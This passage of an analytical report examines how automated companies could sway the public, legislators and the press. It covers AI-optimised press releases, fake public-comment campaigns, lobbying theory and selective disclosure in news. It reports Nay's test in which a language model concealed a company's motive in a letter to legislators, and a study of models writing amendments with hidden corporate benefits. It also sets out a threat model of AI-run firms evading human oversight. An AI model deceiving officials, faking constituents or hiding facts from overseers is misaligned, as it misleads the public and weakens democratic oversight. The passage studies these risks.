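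The later steps, measuring the response and adjusting, are less consistent. In a second survey, from autumn 2026, Muck Rack (2026) found that 54% of professionals used AI in measurement and reporting, and that 62% had changed which media outlets they approached because of their measurements. But nearly four in ten teams had no formal method for connecting their work to any outcome. A company that can't tell which messages worked can't select for them, so Shimi's point that real firms are often inefficient also applies to publicity.

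Some vendors already sell the whole cycle, with chatbots as the audience. Notified's *More Than 99% of GlobeNewswire Press Releases Are Cited by ChatGPT* (2026) promotes a tool that edits releases so that AI systems will cite them more often. Notified says the tool's users received 15% more citations than other companies, but companies that buy such a tool may also write better releases without it. It also says ChatGPT or Claude cited 99.3% of the releases it studied, after eight hours on average. By contrast, Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Barely Cites Syndicated News Or Press Releases* describes a count by the marketing company BuzzStream in which newswire services supplied 0.21% of 4 million AI citations. Both can be true, because almost every release could be cited somewhere while newswires remain a tiny fraction of all sources. Newsrooms and press releases on companies' own websites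 did much better on ChatGPT, making up 18% of citations. For example, when asked about the energy company Iberdrola's role in renewables, ChatGPT cited a press release from Iberdrola.

### What could hold the process back

People discount advertising when they recognise it, because they know the company chose the facts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political advertising can have only modest effects per message. Readers cannot discount a message in this way when its source is hidden, as with the DAOs' anonymous news sites, a press release that a newspaper reprints as news, or a chatbot's answer that draws on a company's website. Labelling a message as AI-generated may not help much, since earlier research has not found that such labels make it less persuasive. Such a label also omits who paid for the message, which is more useful to know.

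A company can also fake the approval itself. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* describes marketers who pay networks of accounts to generate online discussion of songs and films until recommendation algorithms promote them and real people take notice. The same article covers an invented election poll that put one candidate 23 points ahead in a race she narrowly lost. Fraudsters have also used false identities to deceive individuals, including an employee of the consultancy Arup who sent them more than $25 million after a video call with fake versions of company executives. These schemes were directed by people, so they show what the tools can do but are weak evidence of what an AI-run company would choose to do. Fake approval would easily mislead overseers who treat popularity as a sign that a company is behaving well.

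In a real market, rivals have a good reason to expose a company's false claims about its products, and could point out, for example, that a watch case sold as silicone contains none. None of the experiments allowed for this, because El and Zou's competing models never rebutted each other and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard from one persuader at a time. But rivals in the production web, like the DAOs that subsidise housing, would all benefit if the public felt relaxed about automated companies in general. Any rebuttal of reassuring claims about them would have to come from human firms, journalists or campaigners, who would need comparable tools and an audience willing to listen.

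The companies that supply AI models could also limit the process. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training a model on the election task, though it allowed the sales and social media tasks. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this power is also a danger. If both sides of an argument depend on the same few suppliers, those suppliers can influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

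False claims can also be illegal. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. El and Zou's watch case example shows the limits of this law. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch promised "high-quality materials", which is too vague to be plainly false. After text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description does not mention, and that claim could break the law. A company worried about lawsuits could filter out claims like the third and keep selecting for approval. Its system would then produce vague praise and true facts that flatter the company, and the selection would still not reward mentioning anything that overseers might dislike.

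## Automated lobbying of legislators and regulators

Public approval makes it easier for a company to operate, but legislators and regulators can order it to stop. No company in Critch's stories lobbies them, but an AI-run company could try to influence them in at least four ways.

| Route | What software could do | What the company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying officials with analysis and draft text | Find relevant bills, study them, write amendments and speeches | An official willing to use the work |
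| Simulating public support | Write and send thousands of different letters | Believable names and addresses, and officials who count letters |
| Giving benefits that make opposition unpopular | Work out whom to reward and how | Money and goods |
| Moving to places with looser rules | Compare laws, plan the move, announce it | Assets that can move, and a government that wants them |

Language models matter most for analysis and simulated support, because both are mostly writing. Gifts and relocation depend much more on what a company owns.

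### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argued that lobbyists usually spend their time with legislators who already agree with them, which doesn't fit the common picture of lobbying as buying votes or changing minds. The evidence for vote buying was also mixed. One careful study of American farm groups found that they won votes on two farm bills with extra contributions of only $180 and $130.

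Hall and Deardorff explain this by legislators' lack of time. Influencing a policy takes work, and a legislator with a small staff cares about many issues, some more than others. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can give a sympathetic legislator research, draft speeches and advance word of how colleagues will vote, so that she can do more of what she already wanted to do.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 working hours a week and spends 20 of them on water pollution. A lobbyist for cleaner water does another 20 hours of research for her. If she still wants a fifth of the total effort to go to water, she will put 24 of the 120 hours into it. She moves 16 of her own staff's hours to other subjects, so the lobbyist's 20 hours add only four to the work on water pollution. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant.

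Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the lobbyist's help increases with the legislator's own effort. If a legislator's office spends *e* hours on water and the lobbyist adds *m* hours for each of them, the total is (1 + *m*)*e*. If the office spends 20 hours and the lobbyist matches each one, the total is 40. But if *e* is zero, the total is zero whatever *m* is. An amendment has no effect until a legislator introduces it, and she also has to contribute her contacts and her standing with colleagues.

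Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest allies, especially those with productive offices, such as committee leaders, and will not lobby opponents. It also explains why public interest groups with no money for campaigns get meetings, since their research is useful. Hall and Deardorff count delaying an unwanted policy as progress, so a company that only wants officials to leave it alone may need just a few well-placed allies rather than a majority.

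### When drafting costs almost nothing

Language models make it easier for lobbyists to produce policy analysis, but they don't give a legislator more committee time or more goodwill among her colleagues. After a certain point, better analysis adds little, and companies have to compete for her attention. Her staff can also use the same models, and an office that can produce a decent analysis of a bill in an afternoon has less need for a lobbyist's.

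Whether automated drafting makes politics fairer depends on who can use it. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's reading of the theory. On this reading, only some causes can supply this help, so legislators spend more time on the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests share, and the process becomes corrupt without anyone taking a bribe. Drafting tools that anyone can afford would reduce this bias. Companies would still know more than outsiders about their own factories, and this advantage would be large in the production web, where outsiders cannot follow how companies produce so much.

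Hall and Deardorff also assume that legislators can tell what a lobbyist wants. This is easy for most human groups, because they have testified, published reports and taken public positions for years. In version 1a, a company's true objective is encoded in a network that nobody can interpret. A legislator who wants cheap housing could accept excellent help from a company that builds cheap houses without knowing what else the company is pursuing.

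Cheap automated text could also let lobbyists use up the staff time of an opponent's office, although Hall and Deardorff's theory rules out taking resources away from opponents. Reading 10,000 messages at a minute each would take staff about 167 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports a mild case in Vacaville, where the vice mayor said AI-generated requests for public records were slowing the city's replies to legitimate ones. An office can filter messages with its own software, but it then risks ignoring real constituents.

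### How capture could change

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in the early 1970s. He argued that an industry often obtains regulation that benefits it, because a company has more at stake in a rule than any single member of the public. Suppose a rule would cost one company $10 million and save ten million people $2 each. The public would gain twice what the company would lose, but only the company would have a good reason to hire a lawyer. Regulators may also rely on the industry for expertise or hope to work in it later.

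A person who would never spend a weekend writing to a regulator over $2 might spend a minute asking a chatbot to do it. Easier drafting therefore weakens one cause of regulatory capture, provided people know about the rule in question. But a company's software could watch every proceeding that affects it, and few people will do the same for $2. Regulators' dependence on companies' expertise could also become worse if only the companies' own systems can explain how their factories work.

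Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests how capture could happen without corruption, since officials can get more done on subjects where someone supplies them with usable work. But the theory is about members of Congress. Regulators have to act within the law and often have to defend their decisions in court, so free analysis may give a company less influence over them.

### Early tests of language models as lobbyists

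In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tested whether a model could find bills that matter to a company and then write to the bills' sponsors. Nay used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. For each of 485 pairs of one bill and one company, the model received the bill's title, a summary and its official subjects, along with the company's description of its business. It classified the bill as relevant or not, with an explanation and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

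The model was right 75.1% of the time. Always answering "not relevant" would have scored 70.9%, so the model got only about 20 more cases right than that simple rule. It improved greatly on the previous model, text-davinci-002, but that model's score of 52.2% was far below the rule's.

Nay's example was the drug company Alkermes and a bill that would make Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, negotiate drug prices. The model's first letter praised the bill and asked for nothing that would clearly help Alkermes. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes. As instructed, the model concealed the company's motive in the next letter, which asked that negotiated prices take into account what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing.

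Later researchers built on this work. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, adopted the relevance task. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) paired 936 bills with companies they might affect and had one model write amendments containing a hidden benefit for a company, while a second model acted as critic. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI systems beat elite debaters is better evidence of how persuasive current models are. However, their participants were members of the public, and an aide who hears from lobbyists every day may be harder to persuade.

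In 2020, Cornell University political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators to compare how often they replied to letters written by students and to letters written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. As Kreps and Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and GPT-3 used these as examples to write more.

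Overall, the reply rates differed by 2%. They were almost identical on guns and health care, and slightly higher for GPT-3 on education, though that difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's letters got fewer replies, by no more than 4%. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father.

A reply shows that someone in the office took an email seriously enough to answer it, but not that the legislator read it or changed a vote. The students' letters were also part of the experiment, so it compared two kinds of invented constituent. Kreps and Kriner reasonably concluded that a large volume of mail is becoming a weaker sign of public opinion, and suggested that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings.

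### The net neutrality comments of 2017

People were faking public support on a large scale before language models could write a convincing letter. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. According to Kreps and Kriner, a campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of these comments, and a college student who supported the rules sent 7 million with an automated script. The New York Attorney General's office later traced the campaign's money to major broadband companies.

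The fake comments on the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were easy to spot because only 6% of all the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. A language model could have written 8 million different ones. But the FCC had proposed the repeal before it received the comments, and it adopted the repeal that December, so the fake comments probably did not decide the outcome.

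### The California air rules

The influence of the comments was more plausible in Southern California. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted seven to five against two rules to discourage gas heating. Companies that made, distributed or installed the appliances would have paid fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. The district expected the cleaner air to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

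*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. This connection gives investigators a lead, but does not show that the gas company paid for the campaign.

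It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says it did not, although the company offers a tool for writing letters and uses it in other campaigns. He would not explain how the company had produced the comments, citing confidentiality agreements. The air district contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. Clevinger suggested that those three might have forgotten.

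The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) treats all the comments as fake, but five replies cannot establish that, and the air district said it had too few to draw a firm conclusion.

People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink agreed, saying in a sponsored interview that CiviClick had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", as Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. He had a commercial reason to say so. He also said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so either the emails or the local governments' opposition could have been decisive.

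A smaller campaign followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering whether to delay rules that would phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters to the regional air district, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. Ten residents told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names. The Council denied using AI.

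The oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The letters had become a scandal by 1 April, so Chevron's money arrived after at least some of them. The Council did not say what the money was for. In all these cases, people chose the target and hired the contractors, and no AI-run company took part. They show that an organisation can hide behind other people's names at little cost, which would be just as useful to an automated company.

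### Benefits and threats to leave

Ordinary cheap goods can win people over much as the gifts to homeowners do in version 1d. Janet Nguyen, a member of the Southern California board, explained her vote by saying that the rules would raise the cost of household appliances and so penalise people. An official who voted to shut down the production web would have to defend much larger price rises. Software could find out which voters care most about which prices, but only a company that makes things cheaply can offer them those low prices.

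In Green's report, Bay Area Council spokesman Rufus Jeffris said California's governor and legislature had backed away from certain rules because the rules were forcing oil refineries out of the state. Countries in version 1c loosen their rules in a similar way, though to attract companies rather than keep them. Jeffris's account needs independent support, since the Council's members include oil companies, but it does suggest that a threat to leave has force because drivers still need petrol.

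An automated company that threatened to leave could not threaten many job losses, because it employs few people, but the government would still lose tax revenue and supplies. Language models can prepare the legal documents for any company's move. A DAO that exists only as software could then leave almost at once, while a company with a factory or mine would have to close it to leave.

### Does cheap text bring power?

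In February 2023, security researcher Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders gave one of the earliest warnings about automated lobbying in Schneier on Security's *Defending against AI Lobbyists*. They imagined AI systems that write regulatory comments, identify the members of Congress with the most influence over a bill and calculate the contribution most likely to win a committee member's vote. They could do this in every state at once and faster than officials could react. If these systems gained unchecked influence over legislation, they could shape the rules that govern AI.

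Schneier and Sanders nevertheless thought the danger came from the people who use these tools, and expected the richest to have most of the tools. They proposed limits on campaign contributions, fuller disclosure, heavier penalties for organisations that benefit from impersonating constituents, and practical help for ordinary people to take part in politics. They did not trust software to detect AI-written text. Their remedies are much less useful if nobody inside the lobbying company is directing it, but disclosure rules and contribution limits could still apply to the company's payments.

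One reply is that lobbyists' power never came from text. Nay concedes that campaign donations are arguably more influential than any writing task. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's article, argued more broadly that AI might give citizens a lobbyist's eloquence but not the power and resources behind it. Hall and Deardorff offer some evidence that donations matter less than this reply suggests. In the mid-2000s, interest groups spent more on lobbying Congress than on campaign contributions and independent campaign spending combined, and legislators regularly met groups that had no money to give. Much of the money spent on lobbying pays for skilled work, and AI makes part of that work cheaper. Access is harder to replace, because officials give it to people they know and trust.

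Opponents can use the same tools. The student in the net neutrality case nearly matched an industry campaign by himself, and Objector.ai, a British service, generates objections to local planning applications. Such objections could slow down even a company that builds factories in six hours. Nay expects nonprofits to benefit because lobbying will cost them less. But the tools offset each other only if both sides use them, and in version 1d the public has little desire to oppose companies that seem to be making everyone rich.

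The argument that agencies weigh substance over volume is strongest for federal regulators, who must consider relevant comments and answer the significant points. They do not decide by counting letters, so ten thousand versions of one argument should carry no more weight than the best version. Elected officials have a reason to count letters, because each one might represent a vote. The Southern California board consists of independently elected and appointed members, which may be why agency staff thought the volume mattered so much.

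### What disclosure rules cover

The main federal lobbying law in the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to make more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. If software does all the lobbying, there may be no individual who meets that definition, and the company could have nobody to register. The Act also excludes comments filed in a public proceeding and does not cover campaigns that urge the public to write in. A federal version of the Southern California campaign would therefore probably go unregistered even if every letter were genuine. Nay asked in 2023 how the law should change to deal with AI.

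Software could also help enforce the existing rules. In *Which bills are lobbied*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) trained models to predict from a bill's text whether anyone had lobbied on it. The models were correct 78% of the time, and 88% of the time when the analysis focused on more heavily lobbied bills. They also identified many bills that had probably been lobbied on but appeared in no disclosure. Investigators could use such predictions to decide which bills to examine, but not to identify the lobbyists.

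California has gone further on impersonation. Its 2019 Bot Act requires automated accounts to be identified as automated when they are used to influence people about politics or commerce, but does not mention AI. After the Southern California case, legislators passed Senate Bill 1159, which, according to the Los Angeles Times, bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Agencies do not have to treat messages from AI systems as human messages. People may still use a chatbot to improve their own letters, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to the legislation tracker GovBuddy (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026) by the law firm Sheppard.

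If CiviClick is right that AI did not write its letters, the new ban would not have applied to them, even if some senders never consented. Other fraud laws might have applied. CiviClick supports the bill and says it already complies. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would make public participation harder without doing much about fraud.

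The new law also does not change lobbying registration. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists the sections it amends, which deal with public records, meetings, and administrative and environmental procedures. California's rules for lobbyists are in a different statute, the Political Reform Act. The ban on false identities would not stop an AI-run company from writing to a legislator under its own name. Existing disclosures might show what the company paid other organisations. They showed Chevron's gift to the Bay Area Council, but not what the money was for.

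## News selected or written by automated firms

The anonymous news sites in version 1d leak only true information. But unlike a legislator who receives a letter from a company, their readers don't know who is trying to influence them. A publisher can badly mislead such readers even if everything it prints is true.

### How true reports mislead

Suppose automated firms are either beneficial or harmful, and a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. The firms have ten effects that a reporter could check, on things like rents, jobs and the local river. Each effect has a 0.7 chance of being good if the firms are beneficial and a 0.4 chance if they are harmful. Four effects turn out to be good and six bad. A news site reports the four good ones accurately and never mentions the others.

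One reader takes the four reports as a random sample. Each good effect is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the firms are beneficial, so the odds in favour of "beneficial" become

1.75⁴ ≈ 9.38 to 1,

which is a probability of 9.38/10.38, or about 90%.

Another reader knows that the site looked at all ten effects and withheld six because they were bad. Each bad effect is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 times as likely if the firms are beneficial, so this reader's odds are

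1.75⁴ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 9.38 × 0.0156 ≈ 0.147 to 1,

or about 13%.

Both people read the same four articles, which contain no factual errors. The site will rarely run short of good effects to report, because even harmful firms have four good effects out of ten on average. In a larger industry with a hundred effects, harmful firms would have about forty good ones, and a reader who took those forty as a random sample would be almost certain that the firms were beneficial.

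The calculation treats the effects as independent, which exaggerates how sure the readers should be. If houses and furniture are both cheap because timber is cheap, the second report adds little to the first. But the gap between the two readers comes from the six missing effects, and it would remain large even if the effects were partly dependent.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that sellers often gain nothing by hiding bad facts if they cannot lie, for example because the law punishes false advertising. Economists call this result unravelling.

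Suppose many firms each have a whole-number score from 0 to 10, with all scores equally common, and each firm can either publish its true score or stay silent. If buyers guess that silent firms average 5, every firm with a score above 5 will publish. The remaining firms average 2.5, so those with a 3, 4 or 5 publish too. That lowers the average to 1, so firms with a 2 publish, followed by firms with a 1. In the end only firms with a score of 0 stay silent, and buyers can infer their score from their silence.

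Milgrom applied the idea to salesmen and to regulated firms that try to influence their regulator. The regulator should assume that any data a firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best reply is then to disclose everything. This works if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect when data is missing.

Readers of a news site usually can't tell when it is withholding information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines sales in which the buyer does not know whether the seller has any information to hide. The seller's product tests sometimes come back inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with an inconclusive result. Some information therefore always stays hidden, and the buyer thinks somewhat better of a bad product than it deserves.

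The example of the ten effects shows how much this uncertainty helps a publisher. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the site checked only four effects and found all of them good, or that it checked ten and published only the good ones. Four good reports are then about equally probable whether the firms are beneficial or harmful (0.138 in each case), so the reader's probability that the firms are beneficial stays at about 50%. This is far better for a harmful industry than the 13% the reader would assign if they knew the site had checked ten.

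An anonymous site makes the reader's problem worse, because readers don't know that the owner has a stake in the subject or has data on the other six effects. Every newspaper leaves out most of what happens, so a missing story about a river looks like an ordinary editorial choice, but the same readers would be suspicious of a company's annual report that had no pollution figures.

Readers could protect themselves to some extent by distrusting all anonymous sites, but the sites in version 1d publish leaks that companies can check for themselves. A manufacturer that confirms a report about its failing supplier has good reason to read the site again. However, checking the published articles doesn't reveal which stories the site chose not to run.

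### The price of silencing the press

A story left out by one site can still reach readers through other outlets, so a company with something to hide may want to silence those outlets too. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, worked out when a politician could afford to silence news outlets.

In their model, the media sometimes obtain proof that the politician in office is bad. They can print it or suppress it, but they cannot invent any. Outlets that print it share an audience worth *a* in total, and if even one prints it, all voters find out. The politician gains *r* from staying in office and can offer each outlet money or favours to keep quiet. Legal limits and the risk of prosecution make favours expensive, so a benefit worth $1 to an outlet costs the politician $τ.

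One might expect an outlet to accept its share of the audience, *a*/*n* if there are *n* outlets. But if all the others have agreed to keep quiet, an outlet that refuses has the story to itself and earns the whole of *a*. The politician therefore has to pay every outlet as if it were the only one with the news. The total is *n*τ*a*, and silence is worth buying only if

*n* ≤ *r*/(τ*a*).

Suppose an exclusive story is worth $1 million to an outlet, staying in office is worth $15 million to a politician, and each dollar of benefit she gives an outlet costs her $2. She would pay $14 million to silence seven outlets, but silencing eight would cost $16 million, so she would pay no one and the story would come out. Each of the seven outlets would receive $1 million in benefits for keeping quiet, compared with about $143,000 if they all published.

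The same reasoning applies when a government offers access instead of money. It can promise an interview to every outlet that drops a damaging story, but if enough outlets get one, it is worth less to each of them than the scoop. An automated company could offer data or factory tours in the same way, and might have more to offer than a politician if nobody outside understands how its factories work.

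Vladimiro Montesinos, who headed Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of his bribes. Besley and Prat note that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

Besley and Prat's comparison of 88 countries also fits the theory. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75% of the market, corruption was higher and the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and do not claim that concentration causes long tenure. Long tenure could instead cause concentration, because a leader who stays in power for decades has time to bring the newspapers into fewer hands.

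Two features of the production web weaken the protection, and the first is how much money the automated firms have. If avoiding a shutdown were worth $15 billion to them, they could afford to silence 7,500 outlets at the prices above. They would still have trouble keeping thousands of bribes secret, and each firm would prefer the others to pay.

The other is the assumption that one honest outlet informs everybody. In version 1d, the DAOs add sites of their own and influence which articles people see, but do not silence any newspaper. In Besley and Prat's basic model this would have no effect, because voters would hear the bad news anyway. But it could have a large effect if most people never come across the one outlet that prints it.

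### Shared owners and AI suppliers

If a hundred newspapers have only five owners, they count as five independent outlets in the model. At the prices above, a politician would have to spend $200 million on agreements with a hundred separate outlets, but only $10 million on agreements with five owners. An owner with other businesses is also easier to reward discreetly. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, and a government could please it by restricting car imports from Asia.

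Besley and Prat published their model long before newsrooms had AI tools, so applying it to outlets that share an AI supplier is an inference. Suppose a hundred independent newspapers use one company's AI system to read public filings and suggest stories. If the system consistently ranks bad news about automated firms low, all hundred may miss the same stories, as if they were a single outlet. This wouldn't require bribing any editors, and editors couldn't refuse to go along, because they would never see what the system passed over.

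A shared supplier is probably less dangerous than a shared owner. An owner can order a paper to drop a story its reporters already have, but a biased system cannot stop a reporter who hears about a polluted river from someone who lives beside it. A newspaper can also run the same filings through a second system and compare the results. This would not reveal a bias that both systems share, which is more likely if both come from companies with the same interest in the subject.

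### How much news software already writes

Automated news is older than chatbots. In 2014 the Associated Press, the American news agency, began using software to write short stories about companies' quarterly earnings. According to Simmons (2017), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, this raised its coverage from about 400 companies a quarter to more than 4,000. The software combined a company's figures with analysts' forecasts and the recent share price.

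The economists Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu used this change to measure the effect of coverage itself. They studied 2,433 mostly small companies whose earnings the agency had not covered before. The agency's staged expansion happened because software was cheap, not because the companies had become more newsworthy. Its stories appeared hours after the companies' own announcements and contained no new information. Even so, trading in a company's shares within two days of an announcement rose by 11% on average once the automated coverage began. The shares also became easier to buy and sell without moving the price, and the economists found no sign of extra volatility.

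These effects were beneficial, but the conditions were favourable, since journalists helped to build the system and it used data that people had checked. Blankespoor warned that someone still has to choose the facts and the wording, and that wording can easily slant a story. The study matters for selective disclosure because investors acted differently once a trusted agency repeated old, public facts. A company that could decide which true facts an agency repeated would have some influence over investors even if it had no secrets to leak.

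Language models have since spread the practice well beyond earnings reports. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland ran Pangram's AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some team members work for Pangram Labs, which sells it. But the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the combined 9%.

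The average hides large differences:

- AI writing appeared in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, and in 9.3% at smaller ones.
- The rate was over 15% at two newspaper groups, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and under 1% at two others, Hearst and Nash Holdings.
- It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for articles in other languages, most of them in Spanish.
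- Science and technology articles had a rate of 16.1%, and articles on crime and law 5.2%.

AI use differs between newspaper groups, which suggests that owners often decide how much AI a newsroom uses, or at least set the limits. If so, there are far fewer independent decisions about AI than there are newspapers.

Readers are rarely told that an article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven authors had disclosed using AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on it. The team also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human, and found at least one invented or unfaithful claim in 41% of the AI-generated ones and 5% of the others. Many of these newspapers are publishing cheap copy without checking it, whereas the DAOs in version 1d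 carefully select true facts.

Opinion pages are closer to publicity than news pages are. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector found AI writing in 4.6% of opinion articles from the summer of 2025 but in only 0.7% of news articles. Regular columnists hardly used AI, and most of the AI writing came from guests, including politicians, scientists and chief executives, whose names and interests at least appear above the article.

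One newspaper in the sample, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. Russell and colleagues could find no details about any of its staff. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counts such sites. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reports an early count of 49. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports a total of 3,006 by 17 March 2026.

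The Decoder reports that the number of sites had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. But doubling to about 3,000 in a year means an average of only about 125 new sites a month, so either growth accelerated sharply or NewsGuard got better at finding the sites. The second explanation is plausible because NewsGuard (2026) had just launched a detection service with Pangram Labs, and it also sells that service.

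The number of sites is weak evidence of how many people read them. Many of the sites exist to earn money from automatically placed advertisements, and some spread propaganda. People set them up and collect the income, but provide little or no day-to-day oversight. The sites show that a news site can now run with almost no staff, which is the easiest part of what the DAOs do.

### Stories that begin as press releases

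A company may not need its own news site if journalists already print its material. Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University examined more than 2,000 domestic stories from British national newspapers in 2006 and concluded that about 19% came wholly or mainly from public relations material. Including news agency copy raised the share to about 60%. The true public relations share was probably higher than 19%, because they counted only material they could trace. The study covers only one country, twenty years ago.

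The AP's earnings stories are a modern example of the same dependence, since they start from figures that companies announce. The law limits what a company can leave out when it reports earnings, but the company has much more freedom in a press release about a new factory. Companies increasingly use AI to write these releases.

Much of this text could reach readers without raising the 9% figure for newspapers. Russell and colleagues describe a *Calexico Chronicle* article about a grant for planting trees at schools. The detector classed the article as human-written, but it contained a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated and that the reporter had probably received from the source. If a reporter rewrote an AI-written release in her own words, the article would contain even less evidence of AI use, although the company's system would still have selected the facts.

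### The European labelling duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the Act's timetable, the duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An exception lets publishers omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has read and approved it. This makes sense if the editor checks the facts, but the wording leaves room for dispute about how careful the review must be. Publishers have a reason to use the exception, because studies cited by Russell and colleagues find that readers consider news less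 credible when it is labeled as machine-written.

A fully automated publisher would have more difficulty using the exception. A company can legally hold editorial responsibility, but a site with no people has nobody to carry out a human review. The publisher could try to argue that its software exercises "editorial control", or pay someone to approve articles in bulk.

Even full compliance would do little about selective disclosure. The labelling duty covers text that AI writes or alters, so the DAOs in version 1d could select favourable articles by human journalists without triggering it. The label also doesn't have to name the site's owner or list the stories the site left out. In the example of the ten effects, a reader who learns that software wrote the four reports still has no reason to move from 90% to 13%. Regulators would also have to identify an anonymous publisher before fining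 it.

### Rival outlets, reporters and leaks

Cheaper publishing should also help honest outlets. In a further version of Besley and Prat's model, anyone can start an outlet by paying a fixed cost, and a lower cost brings in more outlets, which makes the press harder to buy. But the model includes only outlets that gather evidence and want to publish it, so three thousand sites that rewrite other people's articles would not count. A struggling local paper would also accept a smaller payment to drop a story, because it would lose less audience income by doing so.

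More outlets can also make things worse. Besley and Prat mention models in which competition increases bias because readers like having their opinions confirmed, or because reporters have opinions of their own. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when evidence is expensive to disclose, each source may disclose less because others might do it, and an additional source can leave the reader worse informed. For example, two newspapers may both decide not to investigate a mine because each expects the other to pay for the investigation.

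AI tools could lower the cost of that investigation by helping reporters search permits, court files and satellite images. Besley and Prat's model suggests that this would help most at smaller outlets. When a scandal is hard to find, only a few well-staffed newspapers have proof, and a politician can afford to pay them to stay silent. If AI tools let forty more outlets find the same scandal, silencing them all would be too expensive, as it already is when a scandal is easy to find. Russell and colleagues have so far measured how often small newspapers use AI to write, but not whether they use it to investigate.

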